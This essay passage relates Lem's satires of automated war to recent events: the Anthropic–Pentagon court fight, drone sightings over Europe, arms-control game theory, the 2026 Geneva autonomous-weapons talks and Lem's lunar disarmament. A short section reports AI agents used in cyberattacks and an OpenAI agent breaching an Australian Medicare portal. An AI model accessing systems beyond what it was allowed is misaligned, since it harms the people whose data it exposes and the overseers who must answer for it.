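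Anthropic sued, and two courts have reached opposite conclusions. Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures in that case. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel Pentagon order based on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases.

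The appeals court's majority accepted that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

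Lem's loyalty oath for programmers addresses much the same worry as the majority's ruling, that whoever makes the software can limit what its users do with it. The Pentagon did not want a company to restrict how commanders used a weapon. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would, in effect, have required a person to control whether a weapon struck its target. Both sides could therefore say they were defending human control, though they disagreed about which people should have it.

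Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision, but it did not cancel the separate order that the appeals court upheld. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

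## Attacks that cannot be told from accidents

In "The Upside-Down Evolution", governments lose control of their own weapons and can no longer recognise an enemy's. By this stage, Lem writes, "peace was war, and war peace." Corrosive rain destroys roads, power lines and factory roofs, and nobody can tell whether pollution or sabotage made it corrosive. Cattle die of diseases that may or may not be natural. A hurricane that wrecks a coast may be chance, or virus-sized machines may have diverted the air masses over the ocean.

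### Orwell's slogan and Lem's

The phrase recalls "War is peace", a slogan of the ruling Party in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). Orwell's three superstates fight a permanent war that none of them wants to end, because it uses up goods that might make people comfortable and hard to rule. The Party uses propaganda to make its citizens accept the war, and trains them to hold two contradictory beliefs at once. Lem names Orwell and rejects his explanation. In Lem's history, war and peace become confused without any conspiracy, because technology has removed the distinction between natural and artificial things and people can no longer tell deliberate harm from bad luck.

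Lem's heads of state are as confused as everyone else, so even an honest government could not tell its citizens the truth, whereas an honest official in Orwell's world could in principle do so.

Governments in Lem's history do lie, though. To turn its people against a rival, a country stages a "natural" catastrophe on its own territory and makes it so obviously artificial that they blame the rival. Anyone who thinks it through should suspect the government at home, because a competent enemy would have made the disaster look natural.

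Weather had already been used as a weapon when Lem wrote. From 1967 to 1972, American planes seeded clouds over Laos to wash out North Vietnamese supply routes, and a 1977 treaty banned such methods. Even the Americans could not be sure how much of the rain they had caused. An attacker in Lem's history might likewise take credit for a hurricane that would have happened without the attack.

### Why deterrence needs a culprit

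Deterrence depends on knowing who attacked, but the weapons in Lem's history are small and disguised, so their victims can't tell who sent them. Investigators can't question a captured saboteur either, because synsects and artificial microbes can't speak. A government that expects to stay hidden doesn't fear retaliation, so deterrence fails. Since any misfortune might be an attack, Lem's intelligence services investigate crop failures and meteor showers.

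A machine that cannot talk can still be evidence of who made it, so the point about mute saboteurs is weaker than it looks. Some of Lem's synsects have stingers made of heavy, fissionable elements. The mix of isotopes in uranium or plutonium depends on the plant or reactor it came from, so a laboratory might learn more from a dead synsect than from a captured spy trained to lie. Parts are less useful for identifying the maker when manufacturers share suppliers, as many drone makers do.

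Investigators can also look for patterns. In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the government blamed tainted meat. In 1994 the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map of where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The germs had escaped from the laboratory by accident. Evidence that took fifteen years to appear would probably be too late to inform a decision about retaliation.

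A secret attacker also has to choose between doing a lot of damage and staying hidden. Suppose a country has about 100 outbreaks of cattle disease a year. If they occur independently, the total will typically vary by about √100 = 10. An enemy could therefore cause five more without being noticed, but not fifty. Lem's hurricane avoids this problem because a single storm can do enormous damage, and one storm is not enough to reveal a trend.

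A state can also retaliate without being certain who attacked it. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Eight days later the British prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible. By the end of the month more than twenty countries had expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, although British prosecutors didn't charge anyone until September.

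Imperfect evidence can therefore support deterrence, provided that innocent countries are much less likely to be punished than guilty ones. Let *G* be what a government would gain from a secret attack and *L* what retaliation would cost it. If *p* is the chance of retaliation when it attacks and *q* the chance when it does not, the threat deters it when

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *G*.

Suppose an attack would gain a government $1 billion and retaliation would cost it $10 billion. If the chance of retaliation is 30 percent when it attacks and 5 percent when it doesn't, attacking adds $2.5 billion to its expected punishment, so the attack doesn't pay. If the victim grows so suspicious that the chance of punishing an innocent government rises to 25 percent, attacking adds only $0.5 billion, so the attack pays. Lem presents universal suspicion as a result of failed deterrence, but it can also be a cause,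 because a country has less to lose by starting a storm if it may be blamed for natural ones anyway.

Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky found a related effect in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). When one country becomes more aggressive, it draws more of the suspicion for any attack, so the others have less reason to hold back.

The evidence a government needs depends on what it threatens to do. A judgment of "highly likely" was enough to expel diplomats, but few leaders would start a nuclear war on that basis, and fewer would believe a threat to do so. Lem's argument is therefore strongest when applied to nuclear deterrence.

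### Did anyone attack?

Lem's distinctive point is that a country may not know whether anyone attacked it at all. Attribution usually addresses the later question of who carried out an attack. A country that knows it has been attacked can at least list suspects, strengthen its defences and ask its allies for help. Without that knowledge, it may punish someone for an accident or fail to respond to a war.

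Iran was in this position around 2009, when centrifuges at its uranium enrichment plant in Natanz kept breaking. A computer worm, later named Stuxnet, was changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Iranian engineers reportedly blamed bad parts or their own mistakes. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and journalists later traced it to the United States and Israel.

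A natural event can also be mistaken for an attack. In 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in Southeast Asia, where refugees had described a poisonous "yellow rain". In 1983 Meselson and others proposed that the yellow spots, which contained digested pollen, were the droppings of wild bees. The US government never withdrew the accusation.

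### Drones over Europe

Copenhagen Airport closed for four hours on 22 September 2025 after reports of drones, disrupting 190 flights. The next day Danish police said the drones seemed to have "a capable operator", according to TimesLIVE's *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say* (2025). More reports followed from airports and military bases across Denmark.

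Nine months later the police closed the case without a suspect. *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026) reports that they could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been at the airport. Eight of the country's twelve police districts had finished their own investigations by then, and none could establish that illegal drones had flown, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026). But the armed forces had concluded a week earlier that drones flew over military sites several times that month.

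Responding to suspected drones also carried risks. On 28 September 2025, soldiers at the Borris training area in western Denmark fired 43 shots at what they took to be drones. The army long denied that they had fired while a Norwegian passenger plane was passing. *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer* (Grimnes, 2026) reports that the army's chief admitted on 1 October 2026 that they had, though not in the plane's direction. Nothing hit the plane. The army still thinks the targets were probably drones, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender fejl men afviser skud mod fly* (2026).

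Luxembourg had a similar experience a year after Copenhagen, when it temporarily closed its airport after drone sightings between 18 and 21 September 2026. The prime minister, Luc Frieden, said the drones were one to two metres across and had not been bought in a shop. But on 23 November he told reporters that the state's services had no technical proof of any drones, according to *Alerte aux drones* (Marques, 2026).

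Many Europeans suspected Russia, which denies involvement. The fullest case against it comes from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank in London. In *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe*, Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn (2026) examine drone sightings from August 2024 to February 2026. They judge it "highly likely" that the Kremlin ran a drone campaign and likely that ships launched some of the drones, including ships from the "shadow fleet" that helps Russia evade sanctions. In *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe*, Burrows (2026) puts the number of suspected sightings at 144.

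Edwards and colleagues divide attribution into three questions: whether the hardware is Russian, who launched it and from where, and whether the Kremlin is directing a single campaign. All three assume that there was a drone. The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the website Dronewatch examined 61 sightings from autumn 2025 and found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. According to The Insider's *IISS report linking Russia’s “shadow fleet” to drones in Europe*, Dronewatch also says that investigators traced a 2024 sighting at RAF Lakenheath, an American air base in England, to an F-15 fighter, and one in Belgium to a police helicopter. (Lakenheath's security forces responded to drone activity again in November 2026, according to Stassis (2026), in *US forces respond to unauthorized drone activity at RAF Lakenheath*.)

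Edwards and colleagues reply that Europe's radars are poor at detecting small, low-flying drones, so most sightings would go unconfirmed even if they were real. That is a fair point, so the 55 cases prove little either way. But they also call the many false alarms "if anything, analytically consistent with Russian operational design", since Russia wants confusion. Ordinary public anxiety would produce false alarms too, so the alarms are hardly evidence of a Russian plan. People in Lem's history reason the same way. When disasters strike every country, some take this as proof that the causes are natural, and others as proof that all the countries are secretly attacking one another.

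Edwards and colleagues note that Russian-linked ships travel constantly along the coasts where many of the drone sightings occurred. If such a ship is within range on four nights out of five, it will be within range of about 80 percent of sightings, even if every sighting is a misidentified helicopter. The ships' proximity is evidence of their involvement only if they were nearby more often on nights with sightings than on other nights. The Insider reports Dronewatch's objection that no wreckage, control signal or video links any particular drone to a ship.

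The evidence is better in a few cases. Sweden's military jammed a drone near a French aircraft carrier in February 2026 and concluded it had come from a Russian spy ship. On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives turned up at Leipzig/Halle Airport in Germany, a hub for supplies to Ukraine, and the authorities defused it. The Russian embassy spoke of "anti-Russian hysteria", according to the Associated Press's *Mysterious drone flights continue plaguing Europe* (2026).

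Höller (2026), in *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives*, reports that within a month the German government had concluded that Russia was behind the Leipzig attack. Investigators identified two suspects, a Russian intelligence operative and a Belarusian petty criminal. One of them had left a scrap of glove on the equipment that flew the drone, according to Zoria (2026), in *A Russian intelligence operative and a Belarusian petty criminal*. Like a synsect, the drone did not reveal who had sent it, but people had to prepare and launch it, and they left traces. Lem says in *Peace on Earth* that catching saboteurs was child's play while they were still human. Leipzig suggests that, at least when the bomb fails to go off, he was right.

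Leipzig also suggests that government restraint can blur the line between war and peace. Germany named the attacker but did not treat the attack as the start of a war. Governments often prefer to keep such incidents below that threshold, and an attacker can exploit this without hiding its identity.

### Break-ins by AI agents

Cyberattacks using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, rose sharply in autumn 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It said attackers were using existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first sixteen days of October, compared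 with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was more than seven times the spring rate, too large a rise to be chance, but it's uncertain how many of the breaches involved AI.

Many people had a suspect for the drones but no proof of an attack, whereas after a computer break-in, logs and stolen files often prove the attack but the culprit is hard to find. Investigators have traditionally looked for reused code, familiar servers, regular working hours and language mistakes. An AI agent can write new code for each target, work all night and write fluent English or Korean, which makes several of these clues less useful.

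Hackers could plant false clues before they had such agents. In February 2018 a cyberattack disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and its code contained features that pointed to North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that the hackers had forged one of these features, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. AI makes such forgeries easier, but it can also leave a record of the attack with the company that runs the model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions because the model ran on its service. An attacker who runs an open model on private computers leaves no such record, and one who buys resold access may leave only the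 reseller's name.

A break-in may also have no enemy behind it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government did not hear about it until September. Anyone who had discovered the intrusion in those months could reasonably have suspected a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Investigators might have been able to prove from the logs that an intrusion had occurred, but not that any person had meant to attack Australia.

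## Why arms talks fall behind the weapons

The leaders in "The Upside-Down Evolution" reach agreements at summit meetings, but the arms race goes on. Lem gives two reasons. First, each side fears the other. Both build whatever they can on the principle "If we don't do it, they will", and when a country offers to give up a weapon, its rival assumes that it has a newer one in reserve. Second, negotiating an agreement takes longer than making the next important invention, so the agreement is out of date by the time the leaders accept it.

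The narrator adds that mathematicians have proved disarmament impossible. He has seen their model but does not reproduce it. Two much simpler models, one for each argument, show what would have to be true for him to be right.

### The fear of being second

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, must each decide whether to build a new weapon. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each country, with A's number first. The numbers are only an illustration.

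| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. So A builds no matter what it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both build and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that put the generals out of work. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, because each country would gain by breaking it.

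Inspection can change the result. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors find a secret programme early enough for the other country to build the weapon too. A country that cheats can then expect

5(1 − *p*) + *p* = 5 − 4*p*,

which is no better than the 3 it would get by keeping its promise once *p* reaches one half. With these numbers, inspectors can miss almost half of all secret programmes and still make cheating a bad bet.

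Repetition can have the same effect. If the countries face this choice every year, each can hold back until the other builds, and then build every year from then on. Let *d* be the value that a government places today on a point it will receive next year. Holding back for ever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while cheating brings 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year. Holding back is at least as good when

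3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ ½. In other words, a government must care at least half as much about next year as about this one.

Inspection also matters because a country cannot respond to cheating it has not noticed. If cheating stays secret for *k* years, the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ ½. A government with *d* = 0.9 would keep its promise if its rival would notice cheating within six years, but not if noticing took seven.

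All of this assumes that the victim can still respond. Lem's countries fear that a rival will be first to find technologies that give "the ultimate advantage". If the first country to build such a weapon wins for good, the others cannot punish it later. Few real weapons have been so decisive, though. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and the Soviet Union still built its own.

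### Offers that look like tricks

A milder game may fit Lem's history better. Lem writes that the nuclear arms race was heading somewhere "which no one wanted but no one knew how to avoid." If nobody wants the race, each country must value building alone less than both holding back. Changing each 5 in the table to a 2 has this effect. Each country now prefers to hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Fear is the only obstacle, and talks could remove it by convincing each side that the other is sincere.

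In this game a great deal depends on whether peaceful offers really do arouse suspicion. They can, because scrapping an old weapon is cheap for a country that has a replacement. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a secret new weapon. If a rival with such a weapon would certainly offer to scrap the old one, and a rival without it would do so only a quarter of the time, then an offer raises the chance to

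0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50 percent.

Something like this happened with biological weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972, with no provision for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, who helped run that programme before moving to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had thought Nixon was lying.

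An offer to admit inspectors is more convincing, because a country with something to hide usually wouldn't make one. In December 1987, four years after the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks in Geneva, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty banning all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, including the SS-20s and Pershing IIs, and each side's inspectors had checked the other's work. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. Even so, the treaty lasted more than thirty years, which is hard to reconcile with a proof that arms talks cannot produce results.

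Inspectors can also be spies, and for decades Soviet governments rejected most inspections as espionage. In *Peace on Earth*, countries attend disarmament summits partly to learn the enemy's strengths and weaknesses. Nobody could count synsects (synthetic insects) disguised as pollen the way inspectors count missiles, so the argument that fear stalls arms talks is much stronger for the weapons Lem invented than for the real weapons of his time.

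### Greek fire and gunpowder

Lem illustrates the argument about speed with Greek fire, a burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at their enemies from the seventh century. He imagines the ancients debating a ban for so long that by the time they agree on it, Berthold Schwarz has appeared with gunpowder. (Schwarz is a German monk of legend. Gunpowder came from China.)

To put this in numbers, suppose that decisive inventions arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and that talks last τ years. The chance that no such invention arrives during the talks is

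e^(−λτ).

If a decisive invention arrives every three years on average, talks that last twelve years have about a 2 percent chance of ending before the next invention, compared with about 72 percent for talks that last one year.

Faster talks alone would not help for long, because at the same rate of invention the next new weapon would still arrive on average three years after the signing. Wording that covers future inventions helps much more. If a treaty covers nine out of ten of them, one that falls outside it appears only about every thirty years, so the treaty stays up to date for that long on average after it is signed. The chance that no such invention appears during twelve years of talks also rises to e^(−0.4), or 67 percent.

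Lem also assumes that a ban on an outdated weapon is worthless. That may be true if the ban is meant to keep two great powers equal, but a ban on Greek fire would have saved sailors from burning to death whether or not anyone had gunpowder.

A partial ban of this kind already existed when Lem wrote. In 1980 governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate agreements called protocols. One of the first protocols limits the use of weapons designed mainly to start fires or burn people. Its negotiators were thinking of napalm, but their definition would also cover Greek fire.

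### Banning what a weapon does

Treaties can cover future inventions by banning a purpose or an effect instead of a particular device. Diplomats learned the difference from poison gas. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gases. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the enemy trenches. Germany argued that this did not break the ban because it had fired no projectiles.

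The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 avoids this loophole by covering every toxic chemical except those meant for permitted purposes, such as medicine and industry, in amounts that suit those purposes. During the about twelve years diplomats spent negotiating it, Soviet chemists developed a new family of nerve agents, known as Novichok, which did not appear on the convention's lists of chemicals. By Lem's reasoning, the treaty was an anachronism from the start. But the convention already banned Novichok agents as weapons when someone used one against Sergei Skripal in 2018. Its members added such agents to the lists the following year.

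Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had put them into regular use. The ban, a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, covers laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, whatever kind of laser they contain. Armies gave up little, because they could keep the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs and disable cameras.

Even a well-worded ban fails when governments no longer want it. The Hague conference of 1899 also banned, for five years, the dropping of explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. This wording covered aeroplanes, which the Wright brothers first flew four years later. By 1907, bombing from the air had begun to look useful, and although most of the conference's members were ready to renew the ban, France, Germany and Russia refused to sign.

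The usual definition of an autonomous weapon already describes what the weapon does and not how it is built. A new type of drone or a better computer would not get round a ban that used this definition. Checking compliance would be much harder. A drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, and an army could change the software the day after an inspection. A well-worded ban could therefore overcome the problem of speed and still leave each side afraid that the other was cheating. (The powers in Lem's history finally settle on a rule about where weapons may be, and send them to the Moon.)

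### The talks in Geneva

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the 1980 convention since May 2014. An expert group took over the talks in 2017, and in 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In 2023 the members asked the group to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In diplomacy, an "instrument" is any agreed document, binding or not.

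The group's Dutch chair then produced a draft and kept revising it. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries said in September 2025 that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations, and a year later more than 70 agreed.

The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has moved faster, though its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. It passed the first in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, mainly to ask for a report. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the convention's members to begin negotiations. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

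The convention's 128 members had to decide what to do next at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty within a year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 more in 2028. The United States proposed five years of talks on a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

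Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference and that a quarrel over the rights of observers held up the work. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Supporters of binding rules gave up one demand after another to win over Russia and the United States. A "protocol", which would have been binding, became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia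 reportedly objected to both terms, and both were gone by half past three.

The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The members had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and then decide whether it should be binding.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward" in a press release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate goes slightly beyond the 2023 one, since the experts must now write a whole instrument and not just elements of one. But after twelve years, governments still have not agreed that the result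 should be law.

### Who wants a treaty

Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in support of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that this figure includes countries that were only open to negotiating such rules. Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations that would leave open whether any rules would be binding.

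The United States prefers voluntary guidelines and argues that existing law governs warfare. It voted for the General Assembly's 2023 resolution, but the 2026 resolution asked for more, so its two votes are not directly comparable. Russia also considers existing law sufficient and, as JURIST notes, has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests. The Red Cross replies that existing law does not adequately address the particular risks of these weapons.

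China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 its diplomats said they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A Chinese paper from that year defined such weapons so narrowly that the ban would have affected very little. Among other things, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn by itself in ways that exceeded human expectations, so a drone with an off switch would have been exempt. China abstained in the 2023 vote and was not among the five opponents in October 2026.

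India voted against the 2023 resolution. It has long argued that a binding treaty would be premature and that the convention is the right place for the discussion. But it was not among the opponents in 2026, perhaps because the new resolution left the negotiations to the convention. Pakistan, its weaker rival, called for a ban as early as 2013. The fear argument would predict this difference, since a country that expects to fall behind in an arms race has more to gain from stopping it.

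### Delay as a tactic

"Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in Geneva, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). He blamed slow diplomats, as Lem does. But a country that thinks it is winning an arms race has a reason to prolong the talks. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the reluctant countries are the ones with the technology.

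Any member of the convention can block a decision, which makes delay easy. If each of the 128 members had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, all would accept it only about 28 percent of the time.

Delay makes a ban on autonomous weapons harder for armies to accept, although it does not make the definition of such weapons obsolete. In 2014 few armies would have had to give up anything they relied on. Since then Russia and Ukraine have put computer guidance into large numbers of drones, and an army at war will not readily give up the next step toward autonomy. The ban on blinding lasers came early enough to avoid this problem.

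Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one somewhere else, as Løvold suggests. They did this with anti-personnel landmines, which are a very simple kind of autonomous weapon. After the convention's members failed to agree on a ban in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, which they signed fourteen months later. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out, but many other countries destroyed their stocks. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they feared a neighbour that had never joined. Lem's argument about fear, not his argument about speed, explains these withdrawals, since landmines had changed little since 1997.

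UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in 2026, according to ABC News. He leaves office at the end of December, about two years before the new talks are due to finish.

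## Moving the arms race to the Moon

In *Peace on Earth*, new weapons appear faster than diplomats can ban them, so governments cannot agree on which ones to give up. Under the Geneva Agreement, they instead disarm the Earth completely and move the arms race to the Moon, where each country gets a sector in proportion to its territory on Earth. Automatic factories there design and build weapons with nobody present. If war threatens, a country can ask for its weapons back.

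Lem gives money as the real reason for the agreement. Each machine that replaced soldiers had come to cost as much as a jet plane, and even the superpowers could not keep up with the expense. (This contradicts the book Tichy finds in his mailbox, where computing is as cheap as barley.) On the Moon the weapons cost nothing, since the sun supplies the energy and lunar rock the raw materials.

Each country programs its own machines on Earth, and the United Nations' Lunar Agency carries them to the Moon. Generals and scientists watch the unloading and check that everything works. Then they leave together, and nobody, including the Agency, may return.

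The Agency's director boasts to Tichy that the agreement has made four impossible things possible: countries go on arming although they have disarmed, they arm at full speed for free, they cannot launch a surprise attack but keep the right to go to war, and their general staffs still have jobs although the armies are gone. He calls the result *pacem in terris* ("peace on earth"), which is also the title of a 1963 encyclical in which Pope John XXIII argued that lasting peace depends on mutual trust and not on equal armaments. The Geneva Agreement requires no trust, and nobody can tell whether the armaments are equal.

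### Balance by ignorance

This uncertainty is deliberate. Under what Lem calls the doctrine of ignorance, each government knows that its weapons are improving but not how they compare with anyone else's. Since no government can count on winning, none should risk a war. Kirkus Reviews describes the intended result as "a self-adjusting stalemate".

A government cannot get around the doctrine by running a copy of its lunar computers at home. The Agency tried this with identical computers and programs, and each computer developed different weapons. The director compares the attempt to predicting a chess tournament in Moscow by playing the same games in New York.

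Ignorance can prevent a war in some circumstances. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to either of two countries, that fighting costs 60, and that the country with better weapons wins nine times out of ten. A country that knows it is stronger can expect to gain

0.9 × 100 − 60 = 30

by attacking. If neither country knows which is stronger, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 50 − 60 = −10, so neither attacks. But if fighting costs only 40, attacking pays even for a country that knows nothing. The doctrine therefore works only while war is expensive, and free weapons make it cheaper.

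It also assumes that countries without information give themselves an even chance. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. If the generals on both sides put their chances at 70 percent, both expect to gain 10 by attacking, even when fighting costs 60. Secrecy then does harm because it keeps them from correcting their optimism. By Blainey's reasoning, countries that knew their relative strength might not fight at all, since the weaker one could give way beforehand. Secrecy would then mainly protect weak countries from having to give way.

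Spying is another problem. With the same numbers, a country that secretly looked at both arsenals would find itself stronger half the time and could then gain 30, so looking gains it 15 on average. If its rival finds out, the balance can collapse, because a country that has looked and not attacked is presumably the weaker one. The rival can infer that it is the stronger one and has a reason to attack.

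The designers of the agreement expect countries to spy and to sabotage any system meant to detect spying. A second system could guard the first, but it would need a guard too. They settle for two belts of surveillance around the Moon, which operate independently of Earth. The inner belt monitors the sectors, and the outer belt monitors the inner one.

Real arms control has mostly relied on the opposite principle, that each side should be able to see the other's weapons. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972, each promised not to interfere with the other's spy satellites, because each needed to count the other's missiles.

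### Three days away

Keeping the weapons far away has advantages, since a battle on an empty Moon kills nobody. The 1963 treaty that ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere had a similar benefit, because moving the tests underground greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But the treaty did not stop the arms race, and the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded more nuclear devices after it than before.

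Distance protects the Earth less well than it protects the Moon, because an army could travel from the Moon to the Earth far more easily than the other way. A rocket needs a speed of 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth's gravity, but only 2.4 to escape the Moon's. Energy increases with the square of the speed, so leaving the Earth takes (11.2/2.4)² ≈ 22 times as much energy per kilogram. The agreement must also provide a way to bring the weapons back, so it cannot cut the Moon off completely.

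A government that wants to fight must first ask the Lunar Agency for access to its own sector of the Moon. It cannot hide the request, so the country it threatens requests access too. In 1958 an American general, Homer Boushey, argued for a missile base on the Moon for a similar reason. He argued that the Soviet Union would have to attack the base about two days before attacking America, which would reveal the plan, or suffer retaliation from the Moon about two days afterwards.

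Unlike the owners of Boushey's base, who would have understood their missiles, the governments in Lem's story do not know what they would be bringing home. Some of Lem's generals worry that weapons adapted to the Moon might not work on Earth, where everything weighs six times as much and there is air and rain. Tichy cannot remember how the planners dealt with the difference in gravity.

In the year Lem finished the novel, the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed a less fanciful version of the same bargain in *The Abolition* (1984). Countries would scrap their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them within weeks, so nobody could gain a lasting advantage by cheating. The main difficulty, which the economist Thomas Schelling had pointed out in 1962, is that disarmed countries would race to rearm in a crisis, and peace would depend on how much the winner stood to gain.

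On Lem's disarmed Earth, a government that had hidden ten old missiles could destroy its enemy's cities in half an hour, while the enemy's own weapons were still about three days away on the Moon. Schell would have let countries keep defences against a few hidden missiles, but Lem's countries have given those up as well. The threat of bringing weapons back from the Moon also doesn't deter anyone from secretly causing a cattle disease, because the victim would not know whom to attack.

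### The Moon falls silent

For a while the agreement works, and people on Earth enjoy the savings. Then they realise that the sensors can detect weapons crossing a border, but not what is going on inside the sectors.

People begin to suspect that the sectors are working together, perhaps by sending one another messages disguised as moonquakes. Nobody can say what the machines would gain by attacking the Earth, but people compare them to a cancer, which gains nothing by killing its host, and "lunar cancer" becomes a subject for seminars and films. Some scientists report that the moonquakes are increasing. No one believes the Agency's estimate that the odds of an invasion are one in 200 million.

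The public has good reason to doubt the number, because the Agency couldn't estimate the risk without some idea of what was on the Moon, and the agreement prevented anyone from finding out. The agreement was also supposed to produce a silent Moon, so the silence isn't evidence for or against a conspiracy. Under the doctrine, each government could at least assume that its rivals were as ignorant as it was, but that isn't reassuring if the danger is the Moon itself.

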